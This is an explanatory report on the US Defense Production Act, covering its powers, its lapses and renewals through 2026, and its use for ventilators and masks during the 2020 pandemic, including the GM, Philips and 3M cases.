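# The Defense Production Act in Crises and for AI: Late, Uneven and Widening Use

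## What the Defense Production Act allows and how it is used

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act) is a United States law that gives the president powers over private industry for the national defense. It lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders, pay for new production capacity and require companies to answer questions. The Defense Department relies on it constantly. Presidents have also used it, or threatened to, for ventilators, masks, vaccines, baby formula, energy and, since 2023, artificial intelligence.

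Members of Congress have disagreed about these wider uses. Some urged the Trump administration to invoke the Act faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, while others objected when the Biden administration spent money under it on clean energy, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Whether either complaint is fair depends partly on what the Act permits, and it combines several separate powers.

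### The Korean War and the titles that remain

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. The original law had seven parts, called titles, and was considerably stronger than today's Act. Congress let four of the titles expire at the first renewal, in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. Title II had allowed the government to requisition property, Title IV to cap prices and wages, Title V to settle labor disputes, and Title VI to control consumer and real estate credit.

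Three of the Act's titles remain. Title I covers priorities and allocations, meaning whose order a company fills first and who receives a scarce good. Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies for new capacity. Title VII contains the definitions, the power to demand information, the rules for voluntary agreements between companies, and the expiry date.

### Rated orders

The core of Title I is section 101(a), which Levin (2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst, quotes in full in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee. The section lets the president require that a contract take priority over every other contract when the president deems this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". It also lets the president require any person found capable of the work to accept the contract, since a supplier could otherwise avoid the priority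 by declining the business. The only exception is employment contracts, so the government cannot use Title I to assign workers to jobs.

In practice, the power works through rated orders, which a supplier must accept and fill before its unrated orders. The Commerce Department administers the main set of rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Each rated order carries a delivery date and one of two ratings, DO or DX. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both.

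Suppose a plant builds 100 industrial pumps a month and has already sold all the pumps it will make from January through June. In early January, a federal agency sends it a rated order for 60 pumps, due on March 31. The plant must accept the order even though it is fully booked, because its earlier orders are unrated. It has to fit the 60 pumps into its first-quarter schedule and tell some customers that theirs will be late. If one of them sues over the delay, section 707 of the Act shields the plant from damages that result from its compliance. The plant also needs motors, so it passes the rating on to its motor supplier, which must rearrange its own schedule in the same way.

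The plant will have built 600 pumps by the end of June, the same number as without the rated order. The order changed who got them and when. It may push the owner to add a shift, and a large enough contract may justify a new production line, but priority alone does not add capacity. That limit matters whenever the problem is too little total supply rather than the government's place in the queue.

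The Commerce regulation at 15 C.F.R. 700.13 sets out when a supplier must or may refuse a rated order. If the agency had asked for 400 pumps by March 31 and the plant could build only 300 by then, the plant would have to reject that delivery date, state the earliest date it could meet, and offer to accept the order on that basis. A supplier must also reject a new rated order that would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted, unless the new order has a higher rating. It may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for an item it does not supply. It may not charge more because an order is rated. Suppliers normally have 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, though an emergency order can shorten this to hours.

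That regulation is in some tension with the statute. Section 101(a) covers anyone the president finds capable of performing a contract, but the regulation lets a company reject an order for something outside its line of business. This makes no practical difference for the pump maker, but if the government wants a car company to build medical equipment, it may need the company's cooperation or a more specific presidential order.

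Willfully violating the Act is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would matter little to a large manufacturer. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, which is probably the more serious threat.

### Allocation and the civilian market

When the government places a rated order, it is a customer with priority. Section 101(a) also allows it to allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who receives a scarce good and on what conditions, even if the government isn't buying anything. For example, it could tell a pump maker to reserve half its output for flooded cities, or limit how many pumps any one buyer may take.

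Section 101(b) requires the president to make two findings before the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution so badly as to cause "appreciable hardship". The Research Service describes these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but section 101(b) ties them to controlling civilian distribution. The findings may well be needed for an agency to decide which hospitals get masks, but not for it to order 60 pumps for itself.

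### Routine use in defense

Most uses of Title I are for defense, and most attract no attention. The Defense Department estimated in 2020 that it placed about 300,000 rated orders a year. That estimate is old and clearly rounded, but even if it were off by a factor of ten, the Act would still be a routine tool of military procurement. So when people call the Act dormant or unused, they can only mean outside defense.

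There was already a recent precedent for civilian use before the pandemic. After the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used Title I to speed up housing construction and repairs to the power grid. According to Levin, it issued 515 rated orders and contracts between August 25 and November 30 of that year. So at least one civilian agency had staff who knew how to write a rated order before the pandemic began.

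### Subsidies

Title III addresses shortages of production capacity, which rated orders do not address. Section 301 allows loan guarantees, and section 302 allows direct loans. Section 303 lets the government buy goods, commit to buying them later, subsidize production, or install equipment in private factories. A purchase commitment is useful when a company would build a plant if it were sure of a buyer. The money goes to businesses in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, which the Act treats as domestic sources for this purpose.

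Before using section 303, the president must sign a determination, which cannot be delegated, stating that the item is essential to the national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without government action, and that the chosen form of help is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical. The president must also notify Congress of the shortfall. Congress must authorize the actions under a determination once they total more than $50 million.

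These requirements are slow in ordinary times, but the president can waive them during a declared national emergency or on finding that a shortfall would severely impair national defense capability. Once a president has declared an emergency, a lack of money explains delay better than paperwork does, because the subsidies come from the Defense Production Act Fund, which Congress has to finance.

Use of Title III has swung widely. Levin found no sign that it was invoked between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. The Defense Department reported four active projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024. Congress gave the fund about $952 million over fiscal years 2010 through 2019, and at least $4.4 billion over the next six.

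### Questions and voluntary agreements

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information from any person, by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, as necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which mostly uses it to survey particular industries for disappearing suppliers or bottlenecks that might delay military production. Companies that refuse to answer face the same criminal penalties as those that defy a rated order, but they do not have to make, sell or stop making anything. The government based its 2023 reporting requirement for AI developers on section 705, and lawyers dispute whether the section authorizes it.

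Competitors who divide up production or share supply data would normally risk an antitrust suit. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for these purposes, and participants get a legal defense against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims for what they do within an approved agreement.

### Who holds the powers

The Act names the president almost everywhere, but other officials do nearly all the work. President Obama's Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012 and still in force, divides the Title I powers among six departments:

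| Department | Resources it covers |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | Food, livestock, veterinary and plant health resources, farm equipment, fertilizer |
| Energy | All forms of energy |
| Health and Human Services | Health resources |
| Transportation | All forms of civil transportation |
| Defense | Water resources |
| Commerce | Everything else, including construction materials |

Authority is split among departments by type of resource, not by who is buying. The Defense Department is in charge of water, but it places its own rated orders for electronics or steel under the Commerce Department's rules.

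A second restriction is that a department may use the Title I powers only for a program that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The defense secretary makes this determination for military programs, the energy secretary for energy programs, and the homeland security secretary for everything else, including civil defense. In a health emergency, therefore, the health secretary holds the power over medical supplies but needs a determination from the homeland security secretary to use it. The order also requires a secretary who wants to control civilian distribution to make the section 101(b) findings and get the president's approval.

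Since 2012, departments have therefore held most of the legal authority for a crisis before it begins. A president who announces the Act's use may be creating a new authority or drawing attention to one a cabinet secretary already had.

### From invocation to delivery

This makes the date of an announcement a poor guide to when the Act had any effect. Four steps separate a president's words from a finished product:

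1. Invocation. The president publicly cites the Act or signs an order that rests on it. No company owes anybody anything yet.
2. Delegation. A named official receives authority to act, and the responsible officials sign whatever findings the law requires.
3. Order. An agency places a rated order, issues an allocation, awards a subsidy or sends a demand for information. A particular company now has a duty or a contract.
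4. Delivery. The goods, the new capacity or the answers arrive.

Not every case goes through every step. FEMA's 2017 orders needed no new delegation because the 2012 order had already supplied one. Under Title III, the presidential determination covers the first two steps, and the delay after it can be long. In December 2023 President Biden signed a determination that let the health department subsidize domestic production of essential medicines. Ten months later, in October 2024, the department used it to award about $17.5 million to a company making pharmaceutical ingredients, with the funded production still to come.

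A president may also deliberately invoke the Act without issuing an order. A company that expects a rated order has a reason to sign an ordinary contract first, and the public record will then show an invocation but no order. The Act may still have influenced the company, but any influence came through pressure, which is much harder to measure than a dated contract.

### What counts as national defense

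Each of these powers requires a link to "national defense", so the Act's reach depends on how that term is defined. In 1950 the definition centered on the armed forces, atomic energy and military aid to allies. A 1980 energy law designated energy as a strategic and critical material, which brought it under Title I. Congress added emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, to the definition in 1994, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003. The latest change came in 2009, when Congress added homeland security and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, as Levin told the subcommittee.

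The 1994 and 2003 additions did the most to open the Act to civilian emergencies. The 1994 addition allowed FEMA to rate orders for hurricane repairs. The 2003 addition covers critical infrastructure, which the Act defines as physical or cyber-based systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health. The main definition of "national defense" doesn't mention epidemics, but a lawyer can reasonably argue that it extends to respirators, because national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure and critical infrastructure includes systems vital to public health.

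Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the Act has become a general-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition" of national defense. Grabow is right that the Act's use has widened, but the statutory definition has not changed since 2009. Presidents have since interpreted the same words more broadly, to cover baby formula, clean energy and AI reporting. Courts have seldom had to rule on the limits of that interpretation, partly because a company with a profitable government contract has little reason to sue.

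### The expiry date

Most of the Act has always been written to expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950. A few provisions are permanent, including the liability shield in section 707 and the rules for voluntary agreements.

Congress has let the Act lapse twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, so the Act was not formally in force at any point during the 1991 Gulf War, though Congress later renewed it retroactively to cover the gap. The second began when the Act expired on September 30, 2025, and lasted until November 12, when the president signed the law that also ended a 42-day gap in government funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025).

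A lapse in the act does limited damage at first. In 2025 agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but existing rated contracts continued. Agencies could arguably also place new rated orders under umbrella contracts that already carried a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. An agency facing a new emergency that October, however, would have had no priority power.

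Congress has since renewed the Act in short stretches:

| Law | Enacted | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 | 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Stopgap funding law (P.L. 119-37) | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law (P.L. 119-103) | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

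The latest extension of the Act is a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), between provisions on a food aid program and a fee for chemical regulation. The Senate passed the stopgap that contains it 90–6 and the House passed it 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In April, a House committee had approved a bill 41–0 to extend the Act to 2031 and narrow Title I, but Congress has not enacted it.

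As of December 8, 2026, three days before the deadline, Congress had not enacted a further extension. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that the Senate was preparing a large year-end package that might include the annual defense policy bill, while House leaders preferred a standalone funding bill. The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would fund the government until March 19, 2027. The last three extensions were all part of a stopgap funding bill or a defense bill, so the next one probably depends on which of these the two chambers can agree to pass. If neither passes in time, the powers to place new rated contracts and to demand information will lapse together, for the second time in 15 months.

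## Ventilators in 2020

A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. In March 2020, governors and hospitals feared that COVID-19 would leave them tens of thousands of ventilators short. President Trump used the Act to order the carmaker General Motors (GM) to build more, which GM was already preparing to do. Few of the ventilators the government ordered that spring arrived before the April peak, and most ended up in storage.

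### From the first emergency to the first contract

Alex Azar, the secretary of health and human services, declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020. His department (HHS) announced its first rated contracts for ventilators 68 days later.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the previous step | Days since January 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Azar declares a public health emergency | – | 0 |
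| March 13 | Trump declares a national emergency | 42 | 42 |
| March 18 | Trump signs Executive Order 13909 | 5 | 47 |
| March 27 | Trump signs the GM memorandum | 9 | 56 |
| April 2 | Trump signs a memorandum on six other ventilator makers | 6 | 62 |
| April 8 | HHS announces rated contracts with GM and Philips | 6 | 68 |
| August 31 | GM delivers the last of its 30,000 machines | 145 | 213 |

Executive Order 13909 invoked the Act and delegated powers under it, but did not direct any company to act. In the order, Trump found that ventilators and protective equipment met the scarcity test in section 101(b), and gave Azar the Title I powers over all health resources needed against the virus. The health secretary had held most of those powers since 2012, but could use them only after a determination from the homeland security secretary. The new order gave them to Azar directly.

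Over the next few days, Trump described the Act as both in use and not in use. *Has President Donald Trump invoked the Defense Production Act or not* (Jacobson, 2020), a PolitiFact article, compiles the statements. On March 18, Trump tweeted that he had signed the order only for a "worst case scenario". On March 19, he told a reporter that he would put the Act into effect if the country desperately needed something. By March 20, he was saying it was in "high gear". On March 22, a CNN host asked Peter Gaynor, the head of FEMA, whether the president had ordered any company to make more critical supplies. Gaynor said Trump had not, and described the Act as leverage.

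At a briefing the same day, Trump compared forcing companies to produce with nationalizing them and pointed to Venezuela as a warning. The comparison overstates what the Act allows. Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and under a rated order the company keeps its factory and gets paid. The White House (2020) answered critics that August, in its own account of the pandemic response, by noting that the Act gives the government no authority to take over factories.

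The Congressional Research Service (2020) noted that, as of March 25, the administration had not yet given industry any public direction under the executive order. Two days later, Trump signed the White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding General Motors Company*, which directed Azar to require GM to accept, perform and prioritize orders for as many ventilators as Azar thought appropriate. The memorandum contains no quantity, price or delivery date. Trump said that day that the government might not need the "full activation".

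The April 2 memorandum, the White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding the Purchase of Ventilators*, had a different purpose. It directed Azar to help General Electric, Hill-Rom, Medtronic, ResMed, Philips and Vyaire obtain materials. These companies already made ventilators and wanted to make more, so Trump had no need to compel them. (He signed a separate memorandum about 3M's masks the same day.)

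The government probably began using its priority power for ventilators later than the White House's August account suggests. The account lists ventilator actions for the manufacturers Hamilton and Zoll as early as March 30, but HHS announced those contracts separately from the ones it had rated under the Act, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS announces new ventilator contracts, orders total over 130,000 ventilators*. The White House's list also shows that FEMA added a rating to Zoll's contract on April 10. So the first rated ventilator contracts came about three weeks after the executive order.

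### What General Motors had already started

GM entered the ventilator business on March 18, the day Trump signed the executive order. A coalition of chief executives introduced it to Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker near Seattle, and GM had people in Ventec's plant the next day. GM began by helping Ventec speed up its own production, Krisher (2020) reported for the Associated Press in *How GM’s ventilator plan went from Trump praise to doghouse within days*. A few days later, GM assigned more engineers and purchasing staff to work out how GM could build the machine at an auto electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Some of Ventec's suppliers could not make enough parts, so GM found replacements among its own suppliers.

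By March 27, GM and Ventec were saying they could build 10,000 ventilators a month starting in April. Trump attacked GM on Twitter that morning, saying the company had promised 40,000 ventilators quickly, was now offering 6,000 in late April, and wanted "top dollar" for them. His trade adviser Peter Navarro said the next day that GM had "dragged its heels for days" before committing to invest in the Kokomo plant.

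The companies described the same week differently. Krisher (2020), in *Trump issues order in effort to force General Motors to produce ventilators*, reported that Ventec, not GM, was negotiating with the government. A Ventec executive said FEMA had asked repeatedly since March 22 how many ventilators the company could build and at what price, without settling on any numbers. Ventec said its figures had changed only because agencies kept asking for different quantities and prices. The two companies did not know how many machines the government would buy until late on March 29, two days after the memorandum.

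Navarro and Ventec may both have been right. A carmaker asked to spend millions refitting a plant has good reason to hesitate when no buyer has committed. A firm purchase order would have removed that reason, and HHS could have signed one as an ordinary contract without using the Act. In *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order*, Trump (2020) called the negotiations productive but also said that GM was wasting time, which did little to settle who was at fault. By Sunday, March 29, he was praising the company again.

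On April 8, HHS announced a contract with GM for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, with 6,132 due by June 1 and the rest by the end of August. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, later listed the contract at $476.1 million and dated it May 4, but cautioned that it could not verify every award date. GM had already indicated that it would mass-produce ventilators with or without a mandate, according to Domonoske's *GM Will Build 30,000 Ventilators For U.S. Government Under Defense Production Act*.

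The price came to about $16,300 a machine, less than the roughly $18,000 Ventec had quoted in March. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had paid a distributor $16,800 for the same device a year earlier. The lower price is weak evidence that the Act saved money, because 30,000 machines is a very large order and Ventec had already offered scaled-down versions for less, though Trump's pressure may have lowered the price a little.

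GM had delivered its first 10 ventilators by mid-April, according to *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Respiratory Therapy reported that GM planned to ship just over 600 that month and almost half the order by the end of June. GM announced that it made the final delivery on August 31, on schedule (General Motors, 2020). The effort was impressive, but output in the first weeks fell far short of the 10,000 a month the companies had forecast. Even the lower forecast of 6,000 machines in late April, which Trump had complained about, proved too optimistic.

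### Whether an earlier order would have brought machines sooner

Many people wanted Trump to act faster. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said on March 22 that the federal government should order factories to make ventilators and masks. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, also called for stronger action, and the main associations of doctors, nurses and hospitals asked Trump to use the Act immediately. They argued that companies acting voluntarily would not meet the need quickly enough.

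Navarro opposed a broad takeover of supply chains, but he agreed that compulsion could speed up production. In its August account, the White House called the GM order a "forcing function" and credited it with getting ventilators into production in 17 days, counting from March 27. But GM began work on March 18, so reaching production took 26 days, the first nine without any order.

Manufacturing experts and the companies said GM could not have gone much faster. Kaitlin Wowak, who studies industrial supply chains at the University of Notre Dame, told Krisher that GM was moving at "lightning-fast speed" in securing suppliers, learning how the machine worked and clearing factory space. Chris Kiple, Ventec's chief executive, said the Act had drawn attention to the need but could not make Ventec move faster. The companies had an interest in saying so, but the physical constraints support their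 claim. Each machine had more than 700 components. Kiple said Ventec was making about 200 machines a month, and the White House gave a lower figure. GM therefore had to multiply a small plant's output many times over.

The gain from acting earlier depends heavily on how much earlier. If Trump had signed the GM memorandum on March 18 instead of March 27, he would have gained nine days at most. GM's contract and April plan imply average output of roughly 180 ventilators a day in May, and nine more days at that rate would have produced about 1,600. That is a generous upper limit, because output was much lower in April and GM was already working during those nine days.

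If the project had started on January 31, 47 days earlier than it did, and had run at the same pace, the 6,132 machines due on June 1 would have been due on April 15, close to the peak. The full 30,000 would have been ready by mid-July. That is a real gain, but it depends on large assumptions. The United States had only a handful of known cases on January 31. GM was still building cars, whereas by late March, GAO noted, the carmakers had excess capacity. The CARES Act, which provided $127 billion for the emergency medical response, did not become law until March 27.

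The Act may have helped more with parts than with GM itself. Because a rating passes down to suppliers, a valve maker with limited output had to serve the ventilator makers first. Azar said at the time that the Act was getting manufacturers what they needed to increase ventilator production. Parts were scarce partly because total supply was too low, so the rating could not have solved the whole shortage, and some of the parts must have come at the expense of other customers. Nobody has measured the net effect, which GAO explained would be difficult because federal procurement data had no field for priority ratings. Only four of the 25 rated medical contracts GAO identified could be recognized as rated in the database.

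The clearest missed chance before March involved Philips, which already had a federal contract to supply 10,000 ventilators for the national stockpile. On January 21, the day officials announced the first American case, Philips emailed HHS and offered to speed up deliveries. HHS did not respond until March 4, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Trump Administration’s Failures in Contract Management and Inept Negotiation* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff.

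HHS then handled the offer badly. Philips suggested a change to the contract that it said would help it deliver faster. HHS agreed the next day, and only afterwards asked how much time the change would save. Philips replied that it could not commit to any earlier delivery. HHS still signed the change on March 11. The change removed every interim deadline and left all 10,000 ventilators due in September 2022. The old terms had required the first 2,500 by June 19, 2020, but Philips delivered 200 that month.

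It is harder to know what a prompt reply in January would have achieved. Philips couldn't promise faster delivery in March, and perhaps couldn't have in January either. Even on the existing schedule, the first machines would have arrived two months after the peak. But answering an email and refusing a bad amendment would have had no downside, and neither required the Act.

### How many machines arrived and how many the country needed

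When the outbreak began, American hospitals and other health care facilities had roughly 160,000 ventilators, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *COVID-19* (2020), an April 15 briefing for members of Congress. As of April 12, the federal government had delivered or was shipping another 10,888 from the national stockpile and the Defense Department, and it had 6,924 still available. During the weeks when the Act mattered most politically, the federal government supplied ventilators it already owned, and the new contracts had barely begun to deliver. HHS expected 6,190 machines from those contracts by May 8 and 29,510 by June 1. On the day HHS announced the GM contract, Michigan Public (2020) noted that the deliveries would come well after the projected peak.

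Demand was far lower than many had feared. In late March, one doctor at the University of Nebraska Medical Center estimated that 960,000 Americans would need a ventilator, though one machine can treat several patients in turn if they don't all fall ill at once. Experts were predicting a shortage of hundreds of thousands of machines, and Cuomo asked for 30,000 more for New York. Trump said on March 26 that he had "a feeling" such numbers were too high, and medical experts contradicted him.

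Trump was closer to the truth about New York. The state received 4,400 federal ventilators, and the federal reserve did not run out. The White House, which had an obvious interest in saying so, later claimed that no American who needed a ventilator had gone without one. The unused stock is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove that every hospital had enough. FEMA told states not to expect a shipment until they needed it to sustain life within 72 hours, which left little margin for hospitals planning for the worst.

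HHS ordered ventilators on a large scale despite Trump's doubts. It placed priority ratings on nine contracts for 180,906 ventilators, initially worth $2.34 billion, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020). Nearly 80,000 of these were to come from two partnerships with carmakers, GM with Ventec and Ford with General Electric. Including unrated contracts, HHS (2020) expected more than 187,000 ventilators by the end of the year.

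The department began canceling orders before the year ended. On September 1, it said the stockpile was full, with nearly 120,000 ventilators ready to ship, according to KFF Health News' *With Stockpile Full, HHS Cancels Ventilator Contracts*. The COVID Tracking Project counted about 2,100 COVID-19 patients on ventilators nationwide around that time, so the stockpile alone held more than 50 machines for each of them. Early September was a lull, and hospitals faced a much larger wave that winter. But the stockpile also held about 11 times as many ventilators as the government had shipped by April 12.

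The number of new ventilators that had arrived by then is less certain. In the summary of GAO's report, officials said HHS had received "nearly all" of the roughly 181,000 by September, but in the body of the report an official said only "the majority". "The majority" is easier to reconcile with a stockpile of 120,000, especially since HHS was by then abandoning its largest order.

### The price paid to Philips

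That order was a second contract with Philips, for 43,000 ventilators at $15,000 each, or $646.7 million with accessories. Philips had agreed in 2014 to sell the stockpile a very similar model for $3,280. The House Oversight Committee's staff found no meaningful difference between the two models' specifications and concluded that the government had overpaid by as much as $504 million.

Navarro led the negotiations. Philips made its first proposal on March 24 and received a letter contract for exactly the amount it had proposed two days later. The committee's staff found no sign in the documents that anyone had tried to lower the price. The rule against charging more for rated orders gives little protection when the buyer accepts the first price. HHS's contracting officers joined after the White House had settled the terms, but they reduced the advance payment from the 50 percent Navarro had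 promised to 10 percent.

The $504 million figure is an upper limit because it assumes that Philips would have sold 43,000 more machines at the price it had agreed to six years earlier for 10,000 machines. Philips said that it had made the cheaper version only in small batches and could increase production of other models faster. The staff answered that the expensive model was also new, since Philips had only begun to introduce it that March.

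The prices other customers paid are a fairer comparison. Between December 2019 and May 2020, 92 other American buyers ordered the expensive model, and none paid more than the federal government. A buyer in Florida, with far less bargaining power, paid $10,400 each for 155 machines. At that price, HHS would have saved about $198 million on its 43,000. Even on this cautious estimate, HHS paid about 44% more per machine than the Florida buyer.

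HHS ended the contract before Philips had delivered a third of the order, according to Government Executive's *The Trump Administration Is Backing Out of a $647 Million Ventilator Deal* (2020). The House Oversight Committee (2020) said in a December letter that ending the contract saved more than $400 million.

### Ordering before the need is known

The surplus does not show that ordering ventilators in March was a mistake. Officials had to choose before they knew how many people would fall ill, and running short would have been much worse than buying too many. American agencies commonly value a life saved at around $10 million when they weigh the costs of regulations. By that standard, spending $2.34 billion on ventilators was worthwhile if officials could expect it to save about 234 lives, which is a small number compared with that month's forecasts.

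The harder problem is that most of the ventilators HHS bought arrived too late for patients in April and could only help in a later wave. By the time most of them arrived, officials could have known much more about how many they needed. This favors ordering sooner and in stages. The slowest work, such as finding suppliers, buying tooling and testing a production line, has to come first and costs much less than a full production run. A government that pays for this work early can decide on the final quantity later. HHS eventually ended the Philips contract and reduced others, but it had committed to the full quantities when alarm was greatest.

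The 2014 Philips contract was an attempt to prepare in this way. The government agreed to pay about $14 million for development, with an option to buy 10,000 ventilators for another $33 million. If Philips had kept to the original schedule, all 10,000 would have been in the stockpile by June 2019, and the federal supply in the spring of 2020 would have been more than 50 percent larger. But Philips fell behind on development, and the Obama and Trump administrations both gave it more time. The Food and Drug Administration did not clear the machine until July 2019, and HHS placed the order that September, four months before the first American case.

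## Masks and other protective equipment in 2020

Hospitals ran short of masks, gloves and gowns in the same weeks that they feared running out of ventilators, but this shortage was harder to fix with one large order. Many companies make protective equipment, much of it abroad, and staff throw most of it away after use, whereas a few companies make ventilators and a hospital can keep one for years. Respirator masks under rated contracts cost about 70 cents each on average, compared with the $15,000 HHS agreed to pay Philips for each ventilator, but the government needed hundreds of millions of masks.

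### What the country needed and what it had

The most sought-after item was the N95 respirator, a tight-fitting mask that filters out at least 95 percent of airborne particles. In early March 2020, HHS estimated that the country would need up to 3.5 billion N95s in a year of severe pandemic. The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, held about 12 million N95s and 30 million looser surgical masks, which together equaled about 1 percent of the estimated need. HHS sent out most of the stockpile's protective equipment that month.

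American factories made about 46 million N95s in March 2020, according to GAO's *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act Authorities* (2021). At that rate, 3.5 billion would have taken them more than six years. Yet before 2020, domestic factories had met most of the American demand for N95s, which came mainly from industries such as construction and mining. Gowns and gloves came largely from abroad, where rated orders have no legal force, and countries all over the world were trying to buy them at once.

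### The order against hoarding

Trump signed Executive Order 13910 on March 23, five days after his first order under the Act. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Hoarding of Health and Medical Resources To Respond to the Spread* (2020), gave Azar the president's power under section 102. That section bans people from accumulating a designated scarce material beyond their reasonable needs, or to resell it above prevailing market prices. HHS designated N95s, surgical masks, gloves, gowns, portable ventilators, disinfectants, and the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine.

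On April 2, the Justice Department and HHS announced that they had confiscated hoarded equipment and sent it to health departments in New York and New Jersey. They paid the owner the equipment's pre-pandemic market value, according to a chronology by AdvaMed (2020), a trade association of medical device makers. In one case that GAO described, the government charged one person and seized more than 100,000 face masks, 10,000 surgical gowns and 500,000 pairs of gloves.

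That is a large stock for one person, but it equals less than 1 percent of the surgical masks and gloves that states and local governments were still requesting from FEMA in September. The threat of prosecution may have kept other resellers from hoarding, but nobody can measure that effect. The threat was also vague because the Act does not define an excess over "prevailing market prices", as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Defense Production Act (DPA) Developments and Issues for Congress* (2020). When prices were rising daily, a reseller could not easily know which price was illegal.

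### The order on 3M and the dispute over exports

HHS was already buying N95s from 3M, a Minnesota manufacturer, when Trump singled the company out. GAO's list of rated contracts includes one with 3M for $172.9 million, dated March 26, and others with Honeywell and O&M Halyard from before the end of the month. Agencies can add a rating after they award a contract, so the ratings may not have been in force in March.

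On April 2, Trump signed the *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company*. It directed the homeland security secretary, acting through FEMA, to use "any and all authority" under the Act to acquire as many N95s from 3M as FEMA's administrator thought appropriate. Like the GM memorandum, it set no quantity, price or delivery date. It did not mention exports.

3M (2020) said the next day that the administration had separately asked it to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. The company accepted that FEMA's orders would come first but objected to stopping exports. It said it was a critical supplier to health workers in those countries, so ending shipments would have serious humanitarian consequences. It also expected other countries to retaliate by keeping their own respirators, as some had already done, which would leave the United States with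 fewer in total.

3M had a commercial reason to say this, but the quantities support it. The company made 35 million N95s a month in the United States. On April 6, 3M (2020) and the administration announced a plan to import 166.5 million over three months, or 55.5 million a month, mainly from 3M's factory in China. A complete export ban could have redirected only some of the 35 million, because many of those respirators already went to American buyers. China could have held back most of the 55.5 million, and 3M had needed Chinese approval for a shipment of 10 million that same week. China was not a target of the proposed cutoff and might not have responded to it. Still, the United States depended so heavily on imports that it had little to gain from encouraging export bans.

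The April 6 agreement ended the dispute with Canada after four days. BNN Bloomberg's *3M, U.S. reach deal on masks; shipments to continue to Canada* (2020) called the agreement a truce. The administration committed to work on removing export and regulatory obstacles to the imports, and 3M continued its shipments to Canada and Latin America.

FEMA then placed rated orders with 3M, the first for 10 million N95s. FEMA (2020) announced that about 600,000 of those arrived on April 12. The agency eventually ordered 220 million through six orders. By September 10 it had received 166.5 million, exactly the number in the April agreement, so the imports apparently arrived, though perhaps later than planned. The Act gave FEMA a way to buy them, but Chinese permission and 3M's cooperation probably did more to get them into the country.

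### The export rule

Trump pursued export limits anyway, in a weaker form. On April 3, he signed a memorandum directing FEMA and HHS to keep respirators, surgical masks and gloves for domestic use where appropriate. FEMA's rule, an allocation under Title I, took effect on April 7. It required exporters of the listed items to get FEMA's explicit approval and allowed the agency to hold shipments for American buyers.

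The rule had a large exemption from the start for American manufacturers that had exported continuously under agreements since at least January 1 and had distributed 80 percent of their domestic production of the item within the United States over the previous year, according to Mondaq's *FEMA issues additional exemptions to restrictions on export of PPE*. On April 17, ten days after the rule took effect, FEMA added ten more exemptions. One covered shipments to Canada and Mexico, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *FEMA releases exceptions to rule prohibiting exports of PPE* (2020).

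In August, FEMA changed the list to surgical N95s, surgical masks, nitrile (synthetic rubber) gloves and the more protective gowns, the American Hospital Association reported. On December 31, FEMA's *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce and Critical Health and Medical Resources* (2020) extended the restrictions for another six months.

The rule probably added little to American supply. It may have stopped brokers from buying up masks in the United States and shipping them to higher bidders abroad. But the United States imports nearly all its nitrile gloves, so there were few glove exports to block, and the rule exempted much of the ordinary trade in the other items.

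### Paying for more respirators

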